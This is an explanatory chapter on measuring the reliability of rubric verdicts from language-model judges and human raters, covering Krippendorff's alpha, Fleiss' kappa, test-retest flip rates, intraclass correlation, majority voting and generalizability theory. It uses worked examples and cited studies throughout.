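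For an ordered scale whose steps may be unequal, the distance between *c* and *k* is the square of the number of ratings the panel gave from *c* to *k*, counting only half of those at *c* and half of those at *k*. Suppose a panel scored tone as 0 (cold), 1 (neutral) or 2 (reassuring) and gave 10 zeros, 30 ones and 60 twos. The distance from 0 to 1 is (5 + 15)² = 400, and from 1 to 2 it is (15 + 30)² = 2,025. Confusing "neutral" with "reassuring" therefore counts about five times as heavily as confusing "cold" with "neutral". On an interval scale, the two mistakes would count the same.

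The choice of distance can change alpha a great deal. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, from sure loser (0) to likely winner (3). Most disagreements were between neighboring scores. Alpha was 0.76 with either the ordinal or the interval distance, but 0.48 when the calculation treated the scores as unordered labels. Researchers should choose the distance before they see the results, and report it.

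### Fleiss' kappa and missing verdicts

Fleiss' kappa is another coefficient for panels. As Artstein and Poesio explain, it generalizes Scott's pi, an earlier two-rater coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa, despite its name. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own pass rate, while Fleiss' kappa, like alpha, uses one pass rate for the whole panel.

When every rater gives a met-or-unmet verdict on every response, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly the same. Alpha's chance agreement is calculated from pairs of verdicts drawn without replacement, which makes alpha larger by (1 − *K*)/*n*, where *K* is Fleiss' kappa and *n* is the total number of verdicts. With three raters and 100 responses, the difference is usually below 0.01.

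Alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ more when verdicts are missing, because Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of verdicts on every response. In the worked case, it can't include response 4, and it is exactly 0 for the other three. Alpha is 0.11 for those three, and the two matching verdicts on response 4 raise it to 0.33.

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted ratings at random from simulated data. With half the ratings missing, alpha was still within 1% of its true value on average, while Fleiss' kappa was about 25% too low. Fleiss' kappa uses only responses with every rating present. If each of five ratings has a 50% chance of being missing, only about 3 responses in 100 keep all five, so kappa is calculated from very few responses. However, real ratings are seldom missing at random. If the pharmacist skips the answers that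 are hardest to mark, alpha will be too high, and a reader can't detect this from the coefficient alone.

Using one pass rate for the panel also changes how differences in severity affect a coefficient. Hayes and Krippendorff object that Cohen's kappa gives raters a higher score for having different pass rates. In the earlier example, the pharmacist agreed equally often with two judges, but kappa was 0.13 with the judge whose pass rate was similar and 0.26 with the one whose pass rate was very different. Alpha gives 0.13 and 0.20, so the anomaly is smaller but still present. Artstein and Poesio think the objection is overstated, because Cohen's kappa corrects for the chance agreement expected between these particular raters, while alpha corrects for that expected between interchangeable raters. Alpha therefore suits a criterion that other judges will later apply.

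Alpha is no better than kappa with one-sided verdicts. On the referral criterion, kappa was 0.23 and alpha is 0.24.

### The 0.667 and 0.80 cut-offs

By convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data when it is below 0.667. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.80 threshold to Krippendorff's 1980 observation that when content analysts correlated two variables they had coded by hand, the correlations tended to be insignificant if reliability was below 0.8. This was a rule of thumb based on practice in one field, and it assumed that the coders' errors were random.

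Reidsma and Carletta tested what happens when people use the labels to train a classifier instead. They simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, added coding errors and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. Random errors had little effect on what the network learned, even at low reliability. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its measured accuracy was then higher than its real accuracy, because the test labels contained the same mistake. If the true pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8, and no cut-off protects against errors of this kind.

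One suggested test for a pattern in disagreements is to take only the items on which two coders disagree and check whether their labels are still correlated. This test is useless for met-or-unmet verdicts, because two raters who disagree always give opposite verdicts. For these, the useful check is whether the same rater gives the "met" verdict in most of the disagreements.

A fixed cut-off for alpha also allows less disagreement on some criteria than on others, depending on how many responses meet them. Two raters can reach an alpha of 0.80 while disagreeing on 10% of responses if half the responses meet the criterion, but on only 2.6% if 93% meet it. Zapf and colleagues advise caution with general cut-offs for this reason.

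The mix of responses can also push alpha above the threshold. In *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored answers to Reddit questions from 1 to 5. Ordinal alpha was 0.90 for relevancy and 0.85 for faithfulness to the views in the discussion. But half of the items paired a question with an answer to a different question, and the judges gave nearly all of these the lowest score. We can estimate how much these mismatched pairs raised alpha from the published averages and effect sizes, if we treat the scores as an interval scale and assume that a question's real and mismatched scores are uncorrelated. Judges who spotted the mismatched answers but agreed on nothing else would still reach roughly 0.8 for relevancy and 0.7 for faithfulness. The reported alphas therefore don't establish that the judges agree about which of two on-topic answers is better, as they would need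 to for their scores to serve as a reward.

### What a single figure conceals

In the worked case, the two judges agree on every response, and the pharmacist disagrees with them on two. The alpha of 0.33 doesn't accurately describe either the agreement between the judges or their agreement with the pharmacist. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, lists several reasons why raters disagree, including unequal qualifications, unusual prejudices and ambiguous instructions. All of them lower alpha, but they need different fixes.

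The table below shows three invented panels that each marked 100 responses. In all three, the raters were unanimous on 70 responses and split on 30.

| | Erratic pharmacist | Strict pharmacist | Ambiguous criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, judge 1 | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Pass rate, judge 2 | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Pass rate, pharmacist | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Alpha, whole panel | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
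| Alpha without the pharmacist | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Alpha without judge 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Alpha without judge 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The last three rows give alpha with one rater left out. With three raters, this leaves a pair, so these are also the pairwise alphas. In a larger panel, both are worth computing because two raters who share an unusual reading of a criterion can agree well with each other and poorly with everyone else.

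Leaving out the pharmacist raises alpha sharply in the first two panels, and the pass rates show which of them has a severity problem. In the third panel, alpha is the same whichever rater is left out. This suggests that the criterion is ambiguous, though three careless raters would produce the same numbers. Carelessness is unlikely if the same panel reaches an alpha of 0.9 on the alcohol warning. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* (2008) develops separate measures of systematic and random disagreement to report with alpha.

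Dropping the pharmacist just because alpha rises would be a mistake. The rater who disagrees may be the only one who is right, particularly when the other two are language models that make the same mistakes. Krippendorff requires raters to work independently and warns that raters who discuss their decisions produce deceptively high agreement. Two judges built on the same underlying model are hardly independent either, even though they never discuss their decisions.

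### Ruling out severity in the MÖVE benchmark

Judges who differ only in severity still put responses in the same order, so their rank correlation would be high even if alpha was low. If both are low, the comparison can rule out severity as the main cause of disagreement.

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of language models for German public administration, made this comparison. GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 each scored 200 outputs on every quality that the benchmark leaves to a judge:

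| Quality | Alpha | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness, question answering | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Factual correctness, summaries | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Topic match | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Noise sensitivity | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Only factual correctness in question answering has an alpha above 0.667. The rank correlations are as low as the alphas, so the judges disagreed about which outputs were better as well as how generously to score them. Mistral-Large-3 scored faithfulness more generously than GPT-4o Mini, with an average of 0.898 compared with 0.823. Subtracting that difference from all of Mistral-Large-3's scores would not change the rankings or the weak correlation between them.

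Random variation between runs was not the main cause either. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same output ten times, the standard deviation averaged about 0.05, compared with an average of between 0.10 and 0.22 across the three judges. Dalerci and colleagues then read the outputs with the widest disagreement and found that the judges applied different standards. GPT-4o Mini counted an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. A clearer definition of "faithful" might fix this difference, but adjusting the scores for severity would not.

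The comparison works best on finely graded scales. On faithfulness, average scores were near the top of the scale, so many outputs probably tied, and a stricter judge can change the ranking by breaking ties. The comparison fails with met-or-unmet verdicts. If two raters would rank 100 answers identically, but one marks the best 50 as met and the other only the best 30, alpha is 0.59 and the rank correlation is 0.65. This looks like the MÖVE pattern even though the raters differ only in severity. The evidence for severity is that all 20 disagreements run in the same direction. Asking the judges for graded scores on a sample of answers would also show whether they differ in severity or in ranking.

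### Few responses per criterion

A criterion written for a single prompt may be used to mark only the 16 rollouts of one training step. Suppose three judges mark them, about half the verdicts are "met", and the true alpha is 0.60. The estimate would typically have a 95% margin of error of about 0.30, so it could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90, or from useless to excellent reliability. With 100 responses the margin is 0.12, and reducing it to 0.05 takes nearly 600 responses.

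A sample of 16 responses can be enough to show that a criterion is unreliable. If the judges split on 10 of them, alpha is about 0.18, and even the top of the interval, near 0.50, is below 0.667. It is harder to show that a criterion is reliable. If the judges agree on all 16 responses, finding the criterion met in some and unmet in others, alpha is 1. But judges who split on 17% of responses in the long run, and whose true alpha is only 0.77, would agree on all 16 about one time in twenty.

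Alpha's sampling distribution is unknown, so researchers estimate intervals with the bootstrap, and the results depend on what they resample. Hayes and Krippendorff resampled pairs of ratings and got an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 for the newspaper articles. They also reported a 95% probability that the true alpha was below 0.80 and a 1% probability that it was below 0.70. Reporting these probabilities is a more useful way to apply a cut-off than checking whether the estimate exceeds it.

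However, their interval is probably too narrow. In simulations with 100 items, Zapf and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 60% of the time. The original method treats pairs of ratings of the same item as unrelated, and it holds the expected disagreement fixed. Zapf and colleagues instead resampled whole items with all their ratings, which brought coverage close to 95%. Coverage was closest with 200 items, and the smallest sample they tested had 50, so there is little reason to trust an interval from 16 rollouts. When the raters agree on all 16, every resample that contains both verdicts gives an alpha of 1, and the interval has no width.

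If a criterion recurs across prompts, the same reasoning favors resampling whole prompts, with all their responses and verdicts. Responses to the same prompt tend to be hard to mark for similar reasons. Suppose 20 prompts have 16 responses each, and the correlation between disagreements within a prompt is 0.2. The 320 responses then carry about as much information as 320/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 80 independent ones, so the correct interval is twice as wide as one that ignores the prompts. With only four or five prompts, even this method is unreliable. If a criterion belongs to one prompt, researchers can resample only the responses, and the interval applies only to further responses to that prompt.

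Another remedy is to group similar criteria. Ten criteria of the form "warns against X", with 16 responses each, give 160 responses for one estimate. That is enough to learn whether judges can reliably recognize warnings in general, and it gives a developer some idea of what to expect from a new warning criterion with no data. But the estimate describes the group as a whole, so if nine of the criteria are clear and one is vague, the group's alpha will still be fairly high and the vague criterion will go unnoticed.

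The calculation also has to treat each criterion separately, because pooling criteria with different pass rates inflates alpha just as it inflates kappa. It is safer to compute observed and expected disagreement within each criterion, average each across the group, and then divide the observed average by the expected one. Grouping works best when the criteria share a wording pattern and have similar pass rates. Bayesian estimates are a compromise that pulls a criterion's estimate toward the group average when that criterion has little data.

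## Test-retest consistency of language-model judges

When a language-model judge and a pharmacist disagree about tone, the judge might have agreed with the pharmacist on another run. Test-retest consistency measures this instability separately from disagreement between raters, and it requires neither a second rater nor gold labels.

### Judging the same response several times

The researcher has the judge mark the same response several times, keeping the criterion, prompt, model version and settings fixed. Each run must start afresh, because some software stores a model's replies and returns the stored one when a request is repeated, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent. After repeating this for many responses, the researcher calculates each criterion's flip rate, which is the share of all pairs of runs on the same response in which the verdicts differ.

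Suppose a judge marks one answer on tone five times and gives four verdicts of "met" and one of "unmet". Five runs make ten pairs, and the odd verdict differs from the other in four of them, so the flip rate for this answer is 40%. In general, if the judge marks a response as met with probability *p*, two runs differ when the first says "met" and the second "unmet", or the reverse:

$$P(\text{differ})=p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$$

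If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability *p*, the probability that two runs disagree is 0.18 when *p* is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 0.50 when *p* is 0.5. A judge that gives its usual verdict nine times out of ten therefore gives different verdicts in nearly one in five pairs of runs.

Researchers also report two other measures of instability. One is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict. The other is the share of responses whose verdict changes at least once, which grows with the number of runs. The three can look very different for the same judge:

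| Probability of "met" | Two runs differ | Runs with the rarer verdict | Verdict changes within five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 0.80 | 32% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 10% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 1% | 5% |

Two runs per response are enough to estimate a criterion's average flip rate, and extra responses improve the estimate more than extra runs do. With two runs on each of 100 responses, an estimate of 10% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. More runs per response help show where the flips come from. A flip rate of 10% could mean that the judge's verdicts split evenly on a fifth of the responses and never change on the rest, or that the judge has about a 5% chance of departing from its usual verdict on every response. In the first case, reading the responses with split verdicts may reveal what is unclear about the criterion.

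A low flip rate, like high raw agreement, is weak evidence of reliability when nearly every response meets the criterion. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with runs in place of raters, corrects for this. A flip rate of 3% gives an alpha of 0.77 for the referral criterion, which has a pass rate of 93%, but 0.94 for a criterion with a pass rate of 50%.

### Intraclass correlation for numeric scores

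If the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, counting changed scores treats a move from 8 to 9 the same as a move from 2 to 9. The intraclass correlation (ICC) uses the size of the changes. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between responses:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}+\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}+\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

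The second term in the denominator covers runs in which the judge is more generous overall, and the third covers changes that affect single responses. The result is the reliability coefficient of classical test theory, with runs as the replications. For met-or-unmet verdicts coded as 1 and 0, it is practically the same as alpha across runs.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per answer. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are low partly because the answers were all good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so they varied little in quality. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the quality of the answers had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC would have been 0.92 with the same noise. The standard deviation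 of repeated scores is worth reporting beside the ICC because it depends less on which answers the researcher chose.

### What can vary

The most familiar source of variation is random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. At all three temperatures, the mean of the five scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the level of sycophancy built into the responses, so averaging largely removed the extra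 noise that made single scores less reliable.

Verdicts can change even at temperature zero because of rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order depends on the batch, the set of requests that the hardware processes together. These tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of hardware and found that they barely affected token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. A verdict with a probability near 1 will therefore repeat, while a borderline verdict may depend on other users' requests in the same batch.

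In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured how inconsistent judges remain at temperature zero. Four judges on Google's cloud platform compared each pair of answers ten times. Flip rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of about 5% overall, but all its flips came from roughly one comparison in eight, where the rate was about 40%. Ayyagari did not isolate the cause of the flips. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, offers some evidence that shared hardware contributes. At temperature zero, three of four models running locally became completely stable, while a hosted model did not.

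Verdicts can also vary with the wording of the prompt, the order of the criteria when the judge marks several at once, and the model version, which a provider may change without changing the model's name. Repeating one fixed prompt on one version captures only random sampling and variation in the computation. A criterion with a flip rate of zero in such a test can therefore still get different verdicts after a trivial edit to the prompt.

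Yagubyan's experiments compare some of these sources. The judges also chose the better answer in each pair 50 times at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of runs differed from the most common choice. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced this from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority choice in 5 of 20 cases. Yagubyan also randomized which answer came first, so all of these figures include the effect of any preference for the first or second position. In this design, a judge that always chose the first answer would pick each answer about half the time and appear random, even though its behavior was completely predictable.

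### Small changes to the prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested how prompt wording affects scores on each criterion. Seven judges scored the same material at temperature zero with an original prompt and three variants, which had typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Choi and colleagues then fitted a graded response model, which uses all four sets of scores to estimate a single underlying quality for each response and how scores under each prompt depend on that quality.

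Their measure of consistency, *C<sub>V</sub>*, starts from the responses that received the same score. For each version of the prompt, it takes the variance of estimated quality within each score and averages it. *C<sub>V</sub>* is the standard deviation of that average across the four versions, divided by its mean. A low value means that the scores separate responses about equally well under every version, and Choi and colleagues accept values up to 0.10. The results for four of the judges on the SummEval summaries were:

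| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Consistency | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Fluency | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Relevance | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

For each quality, at least one judge was sensitive to wording. GPT-4o was sensitive only on coherence, where GPT-4o-mini was stable, while GPT-4o-mini was sensitive on consistency and fluency. A developer who tests a criterion with one judge therefore learns little about how another judge will apply it.

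However, *C<sub>V</sub>* can be close to zero even when two prompts give different scores to many individual responses, as long as the scores are equally noisy, so it is not a flip rate. The design also never repeats an identical prompt, so some of the variation may come from the computation rather than the wording. Comparing the flip rate between two wordings with the flip rate within each wording would separate these two sources of variation.

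On conversations from another dataset, more detailed instructions lowered *C<sub>V</sub>* for many combinations of judge and criterion. Asking the judge to reason step by step often lowered it further, but raised it on all five criteria for GPT-4o-mini. Choi and colleagues made only small surface edits to the prompt. They regard a prompt that reorders the rubric or reframes the task as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

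### From near-perfect to poor

Published results on repeated judging vary widely. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times on each item at a temperature of 0.6 and calculated alpha across the runs. The judges decided whether summaries were factually consistent with their articles (the SummaC benchmark) and which of two chatbots had handled a conversation better (MT-Bench):

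| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

They also had the judges score the SummEval summaries from 1 to 5 on each quality. DeepSeek and Qwen reproduced their scores well on coherence and consistency, but all three judges had low alphas on fluency, the only quality on which Llama was the most consistent of the three. A low alpha can mean that scores changed often or that the summaries all received similar scores, so the share of changed scores would help interpret this result. In their early tests, using more runs (up to ten) made no significant difference to self-consistency. On SummaC, adding examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompt changed alpha by less than 0.02.

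Two studies of rubrics found much steadier verdicts. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with rubrics that check individual steps, such as whether the solution expands a product correctly. Their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, marked 10 solutions 10 times each, and its verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983. The check was small. At the average rubric length in their wider sample, 10 solutions would have only about 66 criteria in total, so two or three criteria whose verdicts varied from run to run could account for all of the disagreement.

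Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues ran a larger test in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026). GPT-5.4 marked 400 code changes five times each against fixed rubrics, and 4.8% of its verdicts on individual criteria changed at least once. A verdict that changes within five runs splits 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, so 40% or 60% of the pairs of runs disagree on it. The flip rate, which is the share of such pairs that disagree across all verdicts, is therefore between 1.9% and 2.9%.

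The same kind of conversion makes other studies comparable. In one of them, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had small local models score each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study and judge | What the judge decided | Pairs of runs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | Whether a solution meets each criterion | 1.7% |
| Tiwari, LLaMA-3-8B | Quality of an answer, 0 to 100 | 1.8–2.7% |
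| Gerek and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Whether a code change meets each criterion | 1.9–2.9% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen3-32B | Whether a summary is factually consistent | At most 11% |
| Yagubyan, two judges at temperature 1 | Better of two similar answers | 14–24% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen3-32B | Better of two conversations | 26–39% |

Much of this range probably reflects how many of the items were borderline. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, while most steps in a solution are either clearly present or clearly absent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows the effect directly, using a judge called Jev that outputs a probability of "met" for each criterion. Over five passes through a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once, and all of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. In Gerek and colleagues'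 study, repeated scores varied about three times as much for code changes with middling scores as for those near the top of the scale.

Consistency also depends on the judge model. On SummaC, Llama's verdicts scored only 59% for agreement with human labels, where guessing would score 50%, so it is unsurprising that many changed from run to run. But a more capable judge is not necessarily more consistent. In Ayyagari's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more consistent than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. More reasoning does not guarantee consistency either. When Gerek and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to medium, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 4.8% to 6.9%. One likely reason is that longer reasoning has more points at which two runs can diverge.

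A scale with more points has more boundaries on which a response can fall. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judge Luna repeated only 71 of 82 scores on graded scales. But the number of points alone does not predict consistency well. Tiwari's LLaMA judge nearly always repeated its exact score on a 101-point scale, while Llama 3.1 was erratic on SummaC's yes-or-no question.

A low flip rate also applies only to the rubric tested. Gerek and colleagues had a model write three separate rubrics for each of 100 coding tasks. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between runs with the same rubric.

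### People marking the same work twice

Consistency is harder to test in people than in language-model judges because people remember their first answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) addresses this by showing annotators the same pair of responses again after a long delay, in reverse order. A language-model judge that keeps no memory between runs can be retested immediately.

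*LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) compared how consistently a human annotator and GPT-4o sorted news texts by topic when each repeated the task later without seeing their first labels. Alpha between rounds was about 0.80 for the person and 0.93 for GPT-4o. The comparison used only one annotator and a fairly concrete task, so it does not establish how consistently people apply a vague criterion such as tone.

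Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks of generated text contain no repeated human verdicts. This matters because an inconsistent expert limits how well any judge can appear to perform.

### Majority votes over several runs

A common remedy for flips is to judge each response three times and keep the majority verdict. The majority is "met" if all three runs say so or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

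$$P(\text{majority met})=p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

If the judge returns "met" with probability *p* = 0.8 on each run, the majority of three runs is "met" with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. Two such majority verdicts differ 19% of the time, compared with 32% for single runs. If *p* is 0.5, the majority is also "met" with probability 0.5, so the verdict from three runs is just as random as the verdict from one. Voting therefore helps most where the judge already leans clearly one way, and does nothing for the responses whose verdicts flip most often.

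Averaging the verdicts works better than taking the majority for undecided responses. When *p* is 0.5, the majority of three verdicts has a variance of 0.25, while their average has a variance of 0.083. The average also shows that the runs disagreed.

Yagubyan estimated how many runs a stable majority requires. A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 87% of the time. The majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%.

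Haldar and Hockenmaier compared majority votes on SummaC with human labels, using balanced accuracy:

| Judge | Single run, mean (standard deviation) | Majority of three | No random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% (2.06) | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% (0.50) | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% (0.32) | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off random sampling makes a judge less accurate, but the evidence is weak because no judge's accuracy fell more than one standard deviation below that of its average single run with sampling. A developer who turns sampling off mainly loses the chance to gain from a vote.

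### Consistent verdicts that are wrong

Majority voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, even when that verdict is wrong. If an answer warns against alcohol but the judge marks that criterion as met only 20% of the time, taking the majority of three runs lowers the chance of a correct verdict to about 10%.

In Tiwari's study, two language-model judges scored consistently but agreed poorly with people. Nine people and the two judges, both run locally, scored 300 answers written by GPT-2, a small, old model. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score on all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so the answers differed in ways that people could recognize, and inconsistent human scoring can't explain the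 judges' low correlations. LLaMA was more consistent than Qwen but less accurate. It scored answers 23 points higher than people did on average, and its mathematics scores were almost unrelated to theirs, with a correlation of 0.026.

The gap also appears with rubric criteria. The judge in the study by Xie and colleagues agreed with itself 98.3% of the time and with human annotators 89.3% of the time (kappa 0.76). If the small repeat sample is typical, random variation explains less than 2 of the nearly 11 percentage points of disagreement with humans. The rest comes from differences that persist from run to run, which may be judge errors, annotator errors or different readings of a criterion.

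A judge can repeat the same verdict but justify it differently each time. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges answer yes-or-no questions about text written for human resources departments, such as whether a performance review had at most 200 words. Verdicts agreed across runs more than 99% of the time. The judges also had to justify each verdict, and on questions that involved counting, as few as 19% of runs shared the most common justification, because the reported counts differed. The verdict stays the same as long as every count falls on the same side of the limit, so comparing verdicts on reviews of around 100 words would not reveal the inconsistent counts. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for these checks.

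## Separating sources of score variance with generalizability theory

With generalizability theory, a developer can use one table of verdicts to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from a judge's inconsistency across runs, disagreement between raters, differences in severity, and real differences between responses. The estimates show whether inconsistency or disagreement is the larger problem, which can't be learned from repeated runs or a second rater alone. They can also be used to predict the reliability of other designs, and so to decide whether extra runs or extra raters would help more. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced the theory in 1963 and developed it in a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

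### Objects, facets and designs

*An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the theory with the example of an investigator who wants to measure students' writing ability. The students are the objects of measurement, so the scores should reflect differences among them. Essay prompts and raters are facets, and the investigator decides which prompts and raters are acceptable. One investigator might accept as a rater any college instructor with a doctorate in English, and another any high school teacher. A student's universe score is their average score over all acceptable prompts and raters.

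Generalizability theory replaces classical test theory's true score with the universe score, and divides its single error term among the facets and their combinations.

For a rubric criterion, the object of measurement is usually the response. If the acceptable raters are all practicing pharmacists, a response's universe score on tone is the share of their verdicts that would be "met". If the acceptable raters are all current language models, the same response may have a different universe score.

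In a crossed design, every rater marks every response. In a nested design, each response has its own raters, as when a different pair of physicians marks each medical conversation. With a nested design, researchers can't tell whether an "unmet" comes from a physician's general strictness or from their reading of that particular answer. Researchers can therefore use a crossed study to predict how a nested design would perform, but not the other way around.

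A generalizability study estimates the variance components, and a decision study then uses them to predict reliability with different numbers of raters or runs.

### Variance components for one criterion

Suppose several raters mark the same responses on one criterion, and each rater does so more than once. The model writes the verdict of rater *r* on response *i* in run *t*, coded as 1 or 0, as a sum:

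$$X_{irt}=\mu+\nu_i+\nu_r+\nu_{ir}+\nu_{t(ir)}$$

Here *μ* is the overall pass rate. The main effects *ν<sub>i</sub>* and *ν<sub>r</sub>* are how far a response or a rater lies above or below it on average. The interaction *ν<sub>ir</sub>* is what remains when a rater consistently marks one response higher or lower than those two averages predict, and the last term is the change from run to run. The model treats the effects as uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total:

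$$\sigma^2(X)=\sigma^2_{i}+\sigma^2_{r}+\sigma^2_{ir}+\sigma^2_{t}$$

The following invented data illustrate the variance components. The judge and the pharmacist each mark 100 answers to the painkiller question twice. The pharmacist never changes a verdict, but the judge sometimes does.

| Verdicts over two runs | Alcohol warning | Referral | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters: always met | 44 | 88 | 30 |
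| Both raters: always unmet | 44 | 2 | 30 |
| Judge met, pharmacist unmet | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Judge unmet, pharmacist met | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Judge changes its verdict | 8 | 4 | 10 |

In half of the last row, the pharmacist's verdict is "met". The data give these components:

| Component | Alcohol warning | Referral | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 0.212 (84%) | 0.025 (39%) | 0.076 (30%) |
| Rater | 0 | 0 | 0 |
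| Response by rater | 0.020 (8%) | 0.030 (46%) | 0.152 (60%) |
| Run | 0.020 (8%) | 0.010 (15%) | 0.025 (10%) |

The response-by-rater component is the largest for tone, which means that the two raters consistently disagree about which answers are reassuring. This suggests that they read the criterion differently. More runs would not resolve this disagreement. A large run component would indicate borderline answers or an unstable judge, and a large rater component would indicate that one rater scores more severely than the other.

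The rater component is zero here because both raters have the same pass rate. Without the second run, the response-by-rater and run components could not be separated, so differences in interpretation between raters would be indistinguishable from random noise.

The percentages can exaggerate differences between criteria. The response-by-rater component makes up 46% of the variance on referral and only 8% on the warning, but its absolute values are much closer, at 0.030 and 0.020. The percentage is high on referral because the responses vary so little on that criterion.

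### Estimating the components

The traditional method starts from mean squares, which measure the variation at each level of the design. For tone, the mean square is 0.631 between responses, 0 between raters, 0.328 for the response-by-rater interaction and 0.025 between runs. Each one also includes variation from the finer levels, so the method subtracts that variation and divides by the number of verdicts behind each average. With two raters and two runs:

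$$\hat\sigma^2_t=0.025,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_{ir}=\frac{0.328-0.025}{2}=0.152,\qquad \hat\sigma^2_i=\frac{0.631-0.328}{2\times 2}=0.076$$

The same subtraction for raters gives (0 − 0.328)/200, or about −0.002. A variance can't be negative, so researchers usually replace such estimates with zero.

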